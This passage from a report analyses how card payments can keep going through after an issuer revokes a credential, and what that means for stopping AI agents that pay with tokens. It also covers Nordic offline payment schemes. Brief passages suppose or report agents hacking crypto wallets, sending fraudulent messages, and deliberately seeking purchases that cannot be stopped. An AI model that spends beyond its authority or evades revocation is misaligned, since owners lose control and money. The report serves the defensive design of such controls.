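The issuer has to pay under either network's authorization rules, because the charge arrived within 30 days. Visa's rules would let the hotel charge up to $2,300, which is 15 percent more than the approved amount, except within the European Economic Area, where the charge must match the approved amount. If a thief was using the card, the issuer may have a separate fraud claim, since Mastercard's time limits for authorization disputes don't affect fraud rights.

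The hotel did nothing wrong. It would have learned of the revocation only if it had sent another authorization request, such as one for $300 of restaurant bills on day 10, which the issuer would have declined. If the hotel's acquirer had waited until day 35 to present the charge, Mastercard would have treated the approved amount as zero, and the issuer could then have refused the charge because the account was closed. Under Visa's rules, the issuer could have disputed the charge for lateness alone.

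Suppose that someone buys $400 of cloud computing online at 10:00, the job runs until 16:00, and the card's owner revokes the card at 18:00. The charge reaches the issuer two days later, within the 10 days that Visa allows, and the issuer pays, as in the hotel case. But the hotel guest had 19 nights left when the issuer revoked the card, so cancelling the open approval and telling the hotel could have ended the stay. The computing job had finished two hours before the revocation, so a shorter clearing period would only change the date on which the issuer pays.

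If the buyer had used only $100 of the $400 in prepaid computing credit, what happened to the remaining $300 would depend on the provider. The credit is a balance on the provider's own books, so revoking the card doesn't affect it.

Many services instead bill after use, which creates the same problem as deferred authorization but over a longer period. Visa lets a remote seller bill up to 90 days after the first shipment in what it calls a deferred payment transaction. A computing provider that stores a card on the first of the month and charges it on the thirtieth takes a similar risk. If the issuer revokes the card on the second, the provider may supply four more weeks of computing, to an AI agent or any other customer, before the issuer declines the charge.

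## Which of these paths an AI agent's purchases can reach

An AI agent's online purchases can reach stand-in processing without anyone's help, and sellers can still fulfill orders that the issuer approved before it revoked the agent's credential. An agent can also run up a bill with a seller that charges later, which creates the same delay as deferred authorization. Offline chip approval requires a card or phone at a terminal, as does nearly every purchase below a floor limit.

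Visa and Mastercard now offer payment tokens designed for agents. These make it easier to cut off one agent without blocking its owner's card, but the networks' public guides to the tokens don't cover what happens when the issuer is unreachable.

### How agents pay by card in late 2026

An agent can pay by entering its owner's card number in a web shop's checkout form. The issuer receives an ordinary card-not-present request, the kind used for remote purchases where no chip or phone is read at a terminal. The issuer may be unable to tell that software made the purchase. To stop the agent, it has to block the number for everyone who uses it.

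Both networks prefer that agents use tokens. Visa says each of its agent tokens is bound to one agent, which can use it only for purchases on the user's behalf. Mastercard built its Agentic Tokens on the technology behind contactless phone payments, stored cards and subscriptions. Under Mastercard's *Agentic commerce framework*, an approved agent types a changing code into the card fields of a merchant's existing checkout form. This spares merchants a lot of work, but it also means the purchase probably goes through the same authorization and clearing systems as any other card purchase, with the same gaps.

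*AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) reports that agents' purchases have grown faster than the industry expected. Mastercard's head of product, Jorn Lambert, attributes the growth to personal agents for ordinary consumers, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. But many consumers still don't want agents to pay for them. *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (PYMNTS, 2026) cites survey results showing that 56 percent of consumers would let agents search for and compare products, but only 37 percent would let them authorize payments.

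### Mastercard's limits on each token

Since August 2026, issuers have been able to attach spending rules to a single agent token. According to Mastercard's *Release Notes July 2026* (2026), an issuer can limit spending per transaction, day, week or month, or over the token's life. It can also make the token single-use or restrict it to certain merchants, merchant categories or places. Mastercard checks each tokenized transaction against these rules and declines any that break them.

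Because the network checks the token rules, they could keep working while the issuer's computer is down. The release notes don't cover stand-in processing, so an issuer would have to confirm this. If the rules do keep working, one could limit one agent to $20 a day even if Mastercard's minimum stand-in limit for the card program were $500. But issuers don't have to support the new rules, and the rules wouldn't apply to an agent using the plain card number.

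Mastercard describes issuers creating and changing these rules after authenticating the cardholder. An issuer that needs to act before it can reach the cardholder would presumably suspend the token instead, which requires the right tools. SoFi Tech Solutions offers its functions for suspending and deleting Mastercard tokens only by special arrangement, with additional setup and costs (*Token Lifecycle Management*). These functions work on one token at a time, so an issuer would need fifty requests to stop an agent with fifty tokens.

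It is also unclear whether an agent's token can be used offline. The same release lets issuers look up whether a token on a device can make contactless payments, which would help an issuer confirm that an agent's token can't be used at a terminal. But Mastercard doesn't specify which capabilities agent tokens have. The field descriptions also look mixed up. The field named for NFC, the short-range radio that phones use to pay, is described as "Magnetic stripe fallback capability". An issuer should test a token before relying on the lookup.

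### Visa's check when an agent collects its credential

In Visa's agent service, a consumer whose card already has a token sets up a passkey (a login credential tied to a device) and then approves an instruction for the purchase. When the agent asks for payment credentials to carry out the instruction, Visa checks the agent's digital signature against a registry of approved agents.

That signature check happens before the merchant requests authorization. If Visa removed an agent from the registry after the agent had collected a credential, the agent's next request for credentials should fail, but the guide doesn't cover whether the credential it already holds would still work. Suspending the underlying token looks like the safer way to stop the purchase, since the authorization request still has to pass through the network's token lookup.

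When Visa launched the service in 2025, VentureBeat's *Visa launches Intelligent Commerce platform letting AI agents swipe your card* reported that consumers could also set spending limits, choose merchant categories and require real-time approval for certain transactions. In its current guide, Visa promises "network-level controls" and notifications to the agent's company when a token's status changes, but doesn't mention stand-in or offline use.

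Some agents connect through an intermediary that holds one Visa identifier for many agent companies. Blocking that identifier could cut off all of those companies. To stop only one company, Visa or the issuer has to act on that company's relationship with the intermediary or on the individual tokens.

### Vouchers for very small payments

In June, Mastercard launched a separate service, Agent Pay for Machines, for frequent payments that may be worth only fractions of a cent (Mastercard, 2026). EconoTimes' *Mastercard Executive Outlines Two Payment Flows for Agentic Commerce* reports that the company sees these payments between agents as complementing consumers' purchases from merchants.

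Mastercard gives the example of a coffee shop that uses an agent to build and launch the shop's web pages. The agent picks suppliers and estimates a budget. The shop approves a spending limit and chooses a funding source, for example a card, a credit facility or a wallet of stablecoins (digital coins that track a currency). A smart contract, a program on a blockchain, records the authorization. The agent then pays the suppliers with vouchers that they can verify without using the blockchain each time. The suppliers later submit their transactions in bundles for settlement, which Mastercard guarantees.

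This design resembles offline chip approval. A valid voucher can prove that the agent had authority to pay, but only a current check can show that the authority is still in force. Mastercard's page doesn't mention revocation, so it isn't clear whether the shop can cancel the rest of a budget or how quickly suppliers would find out. The guarantee also gives suppliers less reason to check.

The spending limit still caps the total charges. Roberts describes a demonstration in which a granola bar maker gives an agent $400 for a social media campaign. If the agent had spent $150 when the owner revoked its authority, vouchers could add at most $250, provided the service enforced the limit and nobody renewed the budget. The owner would also have to check the agent's other sources of money, because blocking a card wouldn't necessarily affect a stablecoin wallet.

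### EMVCo's record of what the consumer wants

An owner's instructions to an agent don't change the status of the agent's payment token. If the owner tells the agent to stop buying groceries but leaves the token active, the issuer will probably keep approving the purchases. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an agent that exceeds a $300 monthly grocery budget with a valid credential.

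One partial answer is to give merchants and banks a signed record of the consumer's approval. The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google* describes such a system, intended to work across agents, wallets and networks. Like a chip's signature, the signature on this record still verifies after the consumer has changed their mind.

EMVCo, the consortium behind the chip card standard, published a draft framework in September 2026 that addresses this problem. It proposes "Intent Services", which would let merchants, issuers and others register a consumer's instructions and look up their current state before, during and after a purchase. EMVCo intends the services to complement signed records, particularly for recurring purchases and budgets that cover several transactions. Issuers and merchants don't have to use them, and EMVCo calls the draft a first step towards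 possible specifications.

If the industry adopts Intent Services, they will add another record that someone has to update when an owner stops an agent. EMVCo's summary of the draft doesn't specify whether a merchant that can't reach the service should allow the purchase (fail open) or refuse it (fail closed). It also doesn't mention stand-in processing or offline purchases.

### Why revocation might seem immediate

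With agents paying online and the networks tracking their tokens, it is tempting to conclude that the old gaps no longer matter. The argument runs like this:

1. Agents buy remotely.
2. Remote purchases always go online for authorization.
3. An online request always meets the credential's current status.
4. Revoking an agent's credential therefore stops its spending immediately.

Agents mostly buy remotely, because software can't hold a card to a terminal. But a person or a device can pay at a terminal on an agent's behalf. An agent might manage a firm's supplies while an employee pays for them with a company card at pickup, or plan routes for a van that has a token for paying tolls. Offline approval is then possible, and the chip's limits and the terminal's settings determine how much can be spent.

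These cases don't always involve the agent's own credential. If an agent orders groceries through a delivery company, the agent pays that company online, and the courier may pay at the till with the company's card. Revoking the agent's credential doesn't affect the courier's card, nor should it. In the supplies example, the employee's card may have its own number. If the issuer blocks only the agent's token, the employee's card will keep working, even at online terminals, because nobody has revoked it.

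Remote purchases can't be approved offline by a chip, because no chip is present at a terminal, and online sellers generally need authorization whatever the amount. But a seller can deliver before requesting it. For example, a computing provider may bill at the end of the month, or a web shop may defer its requests while its link to the acquirer is down. With Mastercard's vouchers, a supplier can collect many small payments before submitting any for settlement, so an individual purchase need not produce its own authorization request.

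Even an authorization request sent immediately may not be checked against the credential's current status, because stand-in processing may handle it without a record of the revocation. Agent tokens reduce this risk because the network itself stores their status, but the issuer has to remember to suspend the token as well as block the main card.

The argument also leaves out approvals that the issuer has already given. Even if every remote purchase were authorized online and checked against the credential's current status, a seller with an approval from last week could still ship the goods tomorrow without sending another request. Revocation would stop spending immediately only if no approved purchase were still awaiting delivery, which is unlikely for a busy agent.

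If the issuer is reachable and a remote seller waits for a new authorization before delivering, revoking the credential stops the purchase within seconds. These conditions probably hold for most new purchases an agent would attempt. Stand-in matters for only a small share of requests because outages are rare, but sellers get approvals before shipping every day. In ordinary conditions, open orders and services billed later are therefore likely to account for more of an agent's spending after revocation than stand-in does.

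### What limits each path

| Path | Physical card or phone needed? | Can an agent reach it alone? | What caps the amount? | How long does the gap last? | Who bears the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in processing | No | Yes | Stand-in limits, and perhaps the token's own limits | Until the network learns the new status or the issuer returns | Issuer |
| Floor limit | Nearly always | Rarely | The floor limit on each purchase, with no combined cap | Until the card expires, unless the merchant has a list of blocked cards | Usually the issuer |
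| Offline chip approval | Yes | No | The chip's limits and the terminal's settings | Until the chip reaches its limits or receives a block | Issuer, under Mastercard's rule |
| Deferred authorization | Yes in shops, no online | Only with online sellers | The merchant's cap or credit limit | Usually up to 24 hours in shops, or a billing period online | Merchant |
| Late clearing, including preauthorization | No | Yes, through orders already placed | The approved amount, plus 15 percent in some cases | Usually 5 to 30 days from approval | Issuer if the charge is on time, otherwise usually the acquirer or merchant |

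The last column covers only the banks and the merchant. When the issuer has to pay for something an agent bought with its owner's permission, it will normally bill the owner. An owner who stops an agent may therefore still owe for everything it had already ordered.

The caps also work differently. A stand-in limit applies to an account, so it can restrain a series of small purchases. A merchant's credit limit applies only to that merchant, so an agent that uses twenty metered services could owe money to all twenty. The total for late clearing depends on how many approvals were open at revocation, which the issuer can look up.

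### A bound on spending after revocation

The most an agent can spend through one path is limited by the path's cap, but the agent may not have time to reach it. Let *C* be the cap, *r* the number of purchases per hour, *a* the average amount, and *L* the length of the gap in hours. Then:

spending after revocation ≤ the smaller of *C* and *r* × *a* × *L*

Adding the results for all the paths gives a bound on the total. The rate and amount should be the highest plausible ones, since an estimate based on typical behaviour could be too low. If a gap lasts several days, a daily cap counts once for each day, while a cap on a token's lifetime spending counts only once.

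These figures are invented. An issuer blocks a card just before a two-hour outage but doesn't tell the network. The account has a stand-in limit of $500 a day. A human shopper makes two purchases an hour averaging $40, while a fast agent makes 600 an hour averaging $2.

| Who is paying, and with what | Rate × amount × length | Cap | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, one stored card number | $160 | $500 | $160 |
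| Fast agent, one stored card number | $2,400 | $500 | $500 |
| Fast agent, ten separate accounts | $2,400 | $5,000 | $2,400 |
| Fast agent, ten tokens for one account | $2,400 | $500 | $500 |
| Fast agent, one token limited to $100 a day | $2,400 | $100 | $100 |

The outage ends before the human reaches the cap, while the agent reaches it in 25 minutes. The cap therefore matters much more for an agent than for a person, and the exact length of the outage matters less. If the outage lasted four hours, the human's bound would double to $320 and the agent's would stay at $500.

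Ten separate accounts raise the agent's bound because each has its own limit. They wouldn't change the human's bound, since one person can make only a limited number of purchases in two hours. Ten tokens for one account shouldn't raise the agent's bound if the network applies the stand-in limit to the underlying account. The row with a $100 limit assumes that the network enforces token limits during stand-in, which Mastercard's release notes don't confirm. If the issuer had suspended the token at the network before the outage, the bound would probably be zero.

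Stand-in processing accounts for only part of the total. Suppose the human also has one approved $150 order that hasn't shipped, while the agent has 40 such orders averaging $25, or $1,000 altogether. Both also use an online service that charges the card 28 days after the revocation and cuts off any customer whose unpaid balance reaches $1,000. The human uses $0.50 of the service a day, and the agent uses $50.

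| Path | Human, stored card number | Fast agent, stored card number | Fast agent, token suspended at the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in during the outage | $160 | $500 | $0 |
| Approved orders not yet delivered | $150 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Service billed later | $14 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Total | $324 | $2,500 | $2,000 |

Suspending the token at the network helps with new requests but doesn't stop orders that sellers already have permission to fulfil. In this example, it removes only a fifth of the agent's total. A limit on the token, such as $300 in approvals a week, would have kept the agent from accumulating so many open orders.

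The agent that reaches its $500 stand-in cap has completed 250 purchases, compared with the human's four. If each purchase pays for a batch of messages or a few minutes of computing, the number of purchases may matter more than the dollar total to the person trying to stop the agent. The machine payments Mastercard describes can be much smaller still, so a modest dollar cap could allow thousands of them.

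### Orders and subscriptions left open

Spending can continue after a revocation even if the agent doesn't try to get around it. An agent that manages a small firm's purchases might have parcels on the way, a hotel booked for an employee and several software subscriptions when its owner stops it. Revoking the card doesn't cancel these orders, so someone has to go through and cancel them.

The agent may be the only party with a convenient list of those orders, and in some cases the documented way to cancel them also depends on the agent. CyberSource, a payment company that Visa owns, provides a function for cancelling a purchase instruction before the agent has used the payment credentials. The agent calls this function when the consumer abandons the purchase. If the owner has switched the agent off, it can't make that call, and an owner who no longer trusts the agent shouldn't rely on it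 to do so. Visa requires such a request to include details of the user's device and proof of the user's verified identity, so anyone cancelling in the agent's place would need those too.

The updater services discussed earlier may let subscriptions continue on a replacement card, but they also report closed accounts. Merchants can get these updates from Mastercard through notices for accounts they choose to watch, checks on demand, or daily batch files. A merchant that relies on the daily file might provide another day of service before it learns of the closure.

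If an issuer replaced a card and linked an agent's token to the new one, as it might for a phone wallet, the agent could keep spending. That would be sensible if the owner had lost the plastic card, but a mistake if they had cancelled it to stop the agent. The issuer therefore needs to know why the card is being replaced before it decides what to do with the tokens.

Recurring purchases can also continue after the permission for them ends. Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* asks what will count as proof that a customer authorized a recurring purchase made through an agent. A merchant might hold a valid record of authorization from January even though the owner narrowed the agent's instructions in March. Unless the merchant looks up the current instructions, it has no reason to think they have changed.

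An agent that deliberately looked for purchases its issuer couldn't stop would depend on the same missing checks. It generally couldn't decide when the issuer's computer fails or what limits the issuer sets. For an agent in ordinary use, an issuer can reasonably estimate exposure from the agent's usual purchase rate and open orders. If the issuer suspects deliberate misuse, it should assume the agent will reach every cap it can, because past spending would be a poor guide to what the agent might do.

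### Evidence from real agents

There is little evidence on how agents behave after a revocation. Roberts mentions agents hacking crypto wallets, which suggests that some will take money nobody gave them permission to use, but doesn't describe an agent spending on a revoked card. Hacking a wallet is a different problem from a revocation gap, because the agent isn't continuing to use a card after its owner has blocked it, and a typical crypto wallet has no issuer that approves each payment.

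The networks' guides for agent payments don't report how many purchases succeed after a revocation either. An issuer could count some of them by checking its own records for stand-in approvals and clearing entries dated after it suspended each agent token. Delivery would be harder to measure, because the date of a charge doesn't show when the customer received the goods or used the service.

When an agent pays with an ordinary card number, the issuer may not know that an agent was involved. EMVCo is considering indicators that would mark transactions made by agents, but it has described them only as possible later work. Without such an indicator, an agent's charge to a revoked card can look the same as a charge the cardholder forgot about.

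## Why payment systems keep working without the issuer

A payment system could decline every card whose status it can't check. That would stop stand-in approvals, offline approvals and sales with deferred authorization, but it would also leave many people unable to buy food whenever a bank or a data line failed. Digital payments made up 91 percent of purchases in Danish shops in 2025, as Jensen and Hélinck (2026) found in *Danskerne betaler mere med mobilen*, an analysis for Denmark's central bank. Cash wouldn't quickly replace them. Kjemtrup (2023), in *Offline card payments as a payment contingency measure*, reports that half of Danes carry less than 100 kroner (about €13) or no cash at all, and that cash machines don't work offline.

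### The case for approving without asking

People can't postpone buying essentials such as food or insulin for long, so their need to pay grows as an outage continues.

Nearly all the cards refused by a fail-closed system, which declines every payment when it can't reach the issuer, are valid. Suppose customers of an unreachable bank attempt 100,000 purchases in a day, and one in a thousand is on a revoked card. Declining everything stops 100 purchases that should fail and 99,900 that should succeed. The one-in-a-thousand rate is made up, but actual losses do seem to be low. *Status på kortbetalingsberedskabet i Danmark* (2024), a report by the Danish Payments Council (Betalingsrådet), cites Nets data indicating that only a very small share of offline card payments end in a loss.

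Revocations can also be mistaken. If a bank's fraud software wrongly blocks a card, the customer can normally call to have it restored, but that may be impossible when the bank's systems are down. A terminal that hasn't received the block may then be the customer's only way to pay for medicine.

A working backup also makes attacks on payment systems less damaging. If payments always failed closed, anyone who could knock out a large processor could stop much of a country from buying food.

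Households could instead keep more cash at home. The Norwegian consultancy Menon (2024) estimated that matching Norway's card backup with cash would cost the public 70 to 160 million kroner a year in lost interest. A cash backup would also depend on every household keeping the cash.

### What Sweden delivered in July 2026

Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, began work with banks, card networks, acquirers and retailers in autumn 2024 on a national scheme for offline card payments. Their agreement, set out in the Riksbank's *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden* (2025), aimed to let adults buy food, pharmacy products and fuel by card during disruptions of up to seven days.

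The scheme uses offline chip approval. The customer has to insert a physical card and enter the PIN, and the terminal must try to go online first. Visa and Mastercard agreed to work towards letting shops accept at least 2,000 kronor (about €200) per purchase at the issuer's risk. The chip in each new card should also allow a total that covers a household's essential purchases for a week. For older cards with lower limits, the issuer is meant to update the chip or replace the card.

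Offline card payment in Sweden started on schedule on 1 July 2026. According to the Riksbank's *Offline card payments* (2026), it covers the vast majority of Visa and Mastercard cards issued to adults by the seven participating issuers. Cardholders can buy fuel offline only at staffed petrol stations. The announcement gives no amounts, and each issuer sets its cards' total limit with the Riksbank, so the 2,000 kronor in the agreement is the best public guide to that limit.

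The agreement doesn't require terminals to hold a list of blocked cards, so after an issuer closes a customer's account, the customer can keep buying at the issuer's expense until the chip reaches its limit. Issuers reduce this risk by giving online-only cards to people they won't allow to overdraw.

In its undated *Payment recommendations for merchants in physical commerce*, Danmarks Nationalbank, the Danish central bank, says Visa now allows offline chip approvals in certain situations at shops such as supermarkets, pharmacies and petrol stations. For Visa cards, this partly reverses the move to zero floor limits.

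### Norway, Denmark and Finland

Norway relies on BankAxept, its national debit card scheme. Finansdepartementet's *Forslag til tiltak for å styrke beredskapen i betalingssystemet* (2025), a working group's summary report for the Norwegian finance ministry, describes the scheme's backup for shops that lose their connection. These shops are guaranteed payment for sales in the first six hours. Since 2021, shops selling essentials have been able to sign up for a seven-day version, which the group proposed extending to four weeks.

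According to BankAxept's *Backup solution*, a shop must get manual authorization from the issuing bank for sales above 2,500 kroner, which lets the bank refuse a blocked card. Sales below that amount don't need this authorization. The issuer generally pays for these sales, but a 2012 ruling by the industry association Finans Norge, *Tolkningsuttalelse om misbruk av betalingsterminaler ved bruk av reserveløsning*, released issuers from paying once a shop had used the standard backup for more than six hours without a break. The working group left open who should carry the risk of a four-week backup, but noted a suggestion that the state could take part of it.

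Denmark has gone further by including phones. Its older system approves chip payments offline, but supermarkets and pharmacies have been adding deferred authorization, which also works with Apple Pay and Google Pay. Danmarks Nationalbank's *Danes are paying more digitally* (2026) reports that all adults can now pay this way in grocery stores and pharmacies for at least seven days. When Nets had an outage in May 2026, many grocery customers didn't notice.

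Under the rules Betalingsrådet described in 2024, the shop generally bore the loss if it accepted a blocked card or token offline. Banks and retailers were negotiating a different way to split these losses in national emergencies.

Finland has recommendations instead of a national scheme. Finance Finland's *On card-based payments during prolonged disruptions* (2025) estimates that card payments could continue for about a week using chip approval and deferred authorization. If a blocked card is used, the merchant bears the loss when authorization was deferred, and the issuer bears it when the chip approved the purchase with a PIN.

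| Country and method | What customers can use | Limit | Who usually bears the loss on a blocked card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, chip approval | Physical card with PIN | At least SEK 2,000 per purchase, and the chip's total | Issuer |
| Norway, BankAxept backup | Physical card | Bank's approval needed above NOK 2,500 | Issuer, within the backup's limits |
| Denmark, chip approval with Mastercard | Physical card, usually with PIN | €200 per purchase, and the chip's total | Issuer |
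| Denmark, chip approval with Dankort, the national card | Physical card, usually with PIN | DKK 20,000 in total | Shop, with a guarantee of up to DKK 8,000 if Nets' central systems fail |
| Denmark, deferred authorization | Cards and phone wallets | None set on the card | Shop, under the 2024 rules |
| Finland, chip approval | Physical card with PIN | The chip's limits, which are not public | Issuer |
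| Finland, deferred authorization | Cards and phone wallets | Whatever the merchant chooses | Merchant |

### Digital euros held on a device

The digital euro is a planned electronic form of central bank money. TechCentral.ie's *Council of the EU backs digital euro for online and offline payments* (2025) reports that member states want it to work online and offline. A committee report on the proposed law was before the European Parliament in June (European Parliament, 2026). If legislators adopt the law in 2026, the first digital euros could appear in 2029, according to Vixio's *Digital Euro Legislative Push Gains Pace, Despite Holding Limit Debate*.

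Unlike ordinary card payments, the offline digital euro would store the money itself on a phone or smart card, protected by secure hardware. According to *Digital Euro* (2026), users could transfer it between devices with no central settlement and no record of the transactions. They would need a connection and identification only to load money or convert it back.

A payment provider could therefore refuse to refill a device but couldn't stop its owner from spending the money already on it. The person paid would have the money at once, without needing later approval. An owner who lost the device would presumably lose the money too, as with cash. To stop an AI agent from spending the money on a device it controlled, someone would have to take the device away or wait for the money to run out.

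The main protection is a cap on how much a device can hold. But comments in the Council of the EU's *DK PCY Questionnaire following the Digital Euro WP 18 July 2025* (2025) show that governments have discussed raising the offline limits in exceptional circumstances. One suggested amendment would keep any increase within the overall holding limit. Raising the limits would help people through a crisis but also increase how much someone could spend with a stolen or misused device.

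### Longer backups and revoked cards

The better equipped a country is for offline payments, the longer a revoked credential may keep working. Kjemtrup acknowledges that during an outage that forces payments offline, banks can't refuse payments or block cards, even for fraud, and can't lower a chip's limits.

A longer outage increases the possible spending on a revoked card much more under some methods than others. Suppose someone spends 500 Danish kroner a day on a revoked card whose chip allows 3,000 offline. The card stops working offline after six days, whether the outage lasts one week or four. With deferred authorization and no chip limit, the same spending reaches 3,500 kroner in one week and 14,000 in four, unless the shops' own caps stop it. A country that wants a longer backup can therefore limit the extra risk better by capping the total offline spending on each card.

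That limit needn't be very high. Kjemtrup puts spending on food, medicine and transport fuel at about 100 kroner a day for the average Dane and 250 for a family of four. A Dankort allows 20,000 kroner offline, more than eleven times the 1,750 that the family needs for a week. Iceland's central bank has been more cautious, enabling offline payments of up to 50,000 krónur per card, though issuers may set higher limits (RegAlert, 2026).

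The Swedish agreement restricts offline payments to essential goods only loosely, because it identifies shops by merchant category and a supermarket qualifies whatever is in the basket. Finance Finland notes that merchants can restrict what customers buy offline, which would keep expensive and easily resold goods out of the scheme.

Requiring a physical card and PIN excludes an agent acting alone, but it also excludes people who have stopped carrying cards. Norges Bank's *Financial Infrastructure Report 2026* (2026) reports that phones are used for 37 percent of payments at the point of sale in Norway. Denmark has already dropped this restriction for deferred authorization, the Norwegian working group wants a backup for phones, and the Riksbank is studying an offline version of Swish, a Swedish phone payment service, so the restriction will probably weaken further.

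Deadlines for reconnecting limit how long a shop can go without checking. Under Norway's six-hour rule, shops that miss the deadline risk losing the issuer's guarantee. Terminal storage can also limit how long a shop stays offline. Betalingsrådet found that Danish grocery and pharmacy terminals held about 1,000 offline payments each, and that some busy grocery stores would run out of space in under three days.

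These limits shouldn't apply once the issuer has answered, so a terminal that receives a refusal shouldn't then treat the purchase as offline. In Norway, Bits' *Regler om BankAxept-infrastruktur* (2016, last updated in June 2026) requires that if an acquirer is being wound up, the processor reject its merchants' requests in a way that prevents them from using the backup. The rule concerns failed banks, but the same kind of reply would suit a blocked card.

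### Stopping an agent during an outage

Suppose a fault disconnects several banks from the card networks from Tuesday morning until Friday afternoon. At noon on Tuesday, a small firm discovers that its AI agent is renting computers to send fraudulent messages. The agent pays with its own token, which is linked to the firm's card from one of these banks. The banks' other customers still need to buy food during the outage.

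The national offline schemes cover purchases at a shop's terminal, so they don't help the agent, whose requests go to the network's stand-in service. If nobody suspends the token there and the daily limit is $500, the agent could spend $2,000 from Tuesday through Friday. If the bank can still reach the network by telephone or a separate connection, it can suspend the token without affecting anyone's grocery purchases.

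| Purchase during the outage | How it could go through | Should it continue? |
|---|---|---|
| A resident buys food with a plastic card and PIN | Offline chip approval | Yes |
| The firm's driver buys fuel with a company card and PIN | Offline chip approval | Yes, up to the chip's limit |
| A shopper pays for groceries in a supermarket's app | Stand-in processing | Yes, up to a modest limit |
| The agent rents more computers | Stand-in processing | No |
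| A seller delivers message credits the agent ordered on Monday | An approval given before the outage | No, and the firm has to call the seller |

The purchases that should continue are mostly made by people who need something soon and can use only a limited amount of it. Refusing them does harm within a day or two. The agent's purchases are remote and fast, and most could wait until Friday. If the firm turned out to be wrong about the agent, the purchases would be delayed by a few days, or an employee could make the urgent ones. So it makes sense to fail open for the food purchases and fail closed for the agent's.

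The two groups overlap. Jensen and Hélinck point out that a payment in a supermarket's app technically counts as an online purchase even when the customer is in the shop. A housebound person might also rely on an agent for groceries. Declining every remote purchase would hurt both customers. The Norwegian working group's proposal for stand-in processing is more precise. Banks could set separate limits for essential goods, so that customers could still buy those but not goods that are easy to resell. A similar setting could allow online grocery purchases while refusing computer rental. If the harmful agent also buys someone's groceries, a person should take over that order.

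If the agent is instead using the owner's ordinary card number, the owner would have to block the card at the network, which would also stop their own online purchases. In Sweden, the owner could still buy food with the plastic card at a disconnected terminal, because the block wouldn't have reached the chip. In this case the revocation gap helps an innocent customer, and the bank can collect the money afterwards.

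An agent would be much harder to stop if nobody knew which credentials it was using. The authorities might then ask the networks to refuse all remote purchases on the affected banks' cards, apart from essentials, for a few hours. That would be costly, since online purchases made up 30 percent of Danish card spending in 2025. But it would be far easier to justify in a country where people could still buy food with a plastic card and a PIN.

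## Ways to close the gaps and what each would cost

In the outage example, the bank could stop the agent without blocking anyone's grocery purchases because the agent had its own token. Most remedies also depend on choices that an issuer, merchant or network makes before anyone needs to revoke a credential. In the table, "existing" means someone already offers or uses the remedy. "Permitted but unused" means the public rules seem to allow it, but no network documents its use for agents.

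| Remedy | Path it closes or narrows | Who must act | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-only credential | Offline chip approval, floor limits, deferred sales in shops | Issuer | Existing |
| Zero floor limit, with a decline if the terminal is offline | Floor limits, offline chip approval | Merchant and acquirer | Existing |
| Single-use token | Repeated purchases by any path | Issuer | Existing |
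| Token that expires within hours | Stand-in processing | Issuer and network | Permitted but unused |
| Low spending limits | All paths that the network or issuer can see | Issuer | Existing |
| Cap on open approvals | Late clearing | Issuer | Permitted but unused |
| Separate number range for agents | None by itself | Issuer and network | Permitted but unused |
| Every revocation sent to the network at once | Stand-in processing | Issuer | Permitted, but a deadline needs a rule change |
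| Agent credentials declined in stand-in | Stand-in processing | Issuer and network | Needs a new Mastercard default or a rule change |
| More frequent billing | Deferred authorization online | Seller | Existing |
| Cancellation of open approvals | Late clearing | Owner, issuer and seller | Existing by request, but an automatic right needs a rule change |
| Status inquiry before delivery | Late clearing | Seller | Existing |
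| Approval turned into a decline within 72 hours | Late clearing | Seller or acquirer | Existing for suspected fraud, otherwise needs a rule change |
| Block on a whole number range | All paths that pass through the network | Visa | Existing in Europe |

### Keeping the credential away from terminals

An issuer can give an agent a card number that works only for remote purchases, with no plastic card and no way to load it onto a phone, so nobody can present it at a terminal. The issuer should also decline any request on that number marked as an in-person purchase, in case someone finds a way to load it anyway.

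This measure has almost no downside for an agent that buys online, but it closes gaps that such an agent could hardly use anyway. It doesn't close the gaps left by stand-in processing, open orders and services billed later. A firm whose driver buys fuel for the agent's deliveries needs a second card, which it has to revoke separately.

For cards used at a terminal, the issuer and the merchant can each rule out offline approval. Mastercard lets issuers choose whether their chips support offline purchases, and a chip without that support must go online or decline. For merchants, Visa's (2017) guide to terminals in the United States specifies a floor limit of zero. Under its minimum action codes, the terminal sends every purchase online and declines it if there is no connection, even when the card is on the terminal's own list of blocked cards.

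The merchant can still defer authorization at its own risk. Visa's guide suggests estimating the loss by applying the usual decline rate to the sales expected during an outage. If a shop sells $20,000 of goods in an outage and issuers normally decline 3 percent of its sales by value, about $600 will go unpaid. If its gross margin is 30 percent, refusing those sales would cost it $6,000 in margin. Most shops would sensibly keep selling, so ending deferred authorization completely would take a rule that goes against their interest.

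Cutting any remaining floor limit to zero matters more without Visa's Card Recovery Bulletin. Marqeta's *26.Q4 Articles Under Development* (2026), a card-issuing platform's list of network changes, reports that Visa would stop distributing the bulletin's files in October 2026.

### Tokens that expire and lists of revoked ones

A credential can stop working because someone reports it revoked or because it expires without being renewed. Both methods have been used for the certificates that prove a website's identity. Browsers long relied on lists of revoked certificates or on live queries to the firms that issued them, but most browsers accepted a certificate if a query got no reply. The industry has since moved towards shorter lifetimes. The maximum for public web certificates fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 47 days in 2029.

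Payment tokens could be set to expire after a few hours. If a token lasts six hours and the owner revokes it at a random point in its life, it has three hours left on average and six at most, even if the revocation reaches nobody. A list of revoked tokens protects only those who have a recent copy, because a terminal with an old list will still accept tokens revoked since the list was made. A terminal can reject an expired token without receiving any update.

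The analogy is limited because a browser checks the certificate itself, whereas a card network looks up the token when a seller requests authorization. That lookup can detect a suspended token as easily as an expired one. A short token lifetime therefore helps mainly when the network is never told to suspend the token, for example because the issuer blocked only the main card or the owner forgot that the agent existed. The network would also have to enforce the expiry itself, because the expiry date that sellers see on a card gives only a month and a year.

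The main drawback of short-lived tokens is that they need frequent renewal. A million tokens that each last an hour need about 280 renewals a second. If the issuer's host has to approve each renewal, an outage longer than the token's life stops every agent from paying, including legitimate ones. Subscriptions need another arrangement, because next month's charge would arrive long after the token expired. Expiry also doesn't affect approvals already given, so a seller can still ship an order that the issuer approved in the token's last minute.

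A single-use token does not need to be renewed, but the one approved purchase stays in force. It is awkward for a hotel that needs another authorization when a guest stays longer.

### Limits that include open approvals

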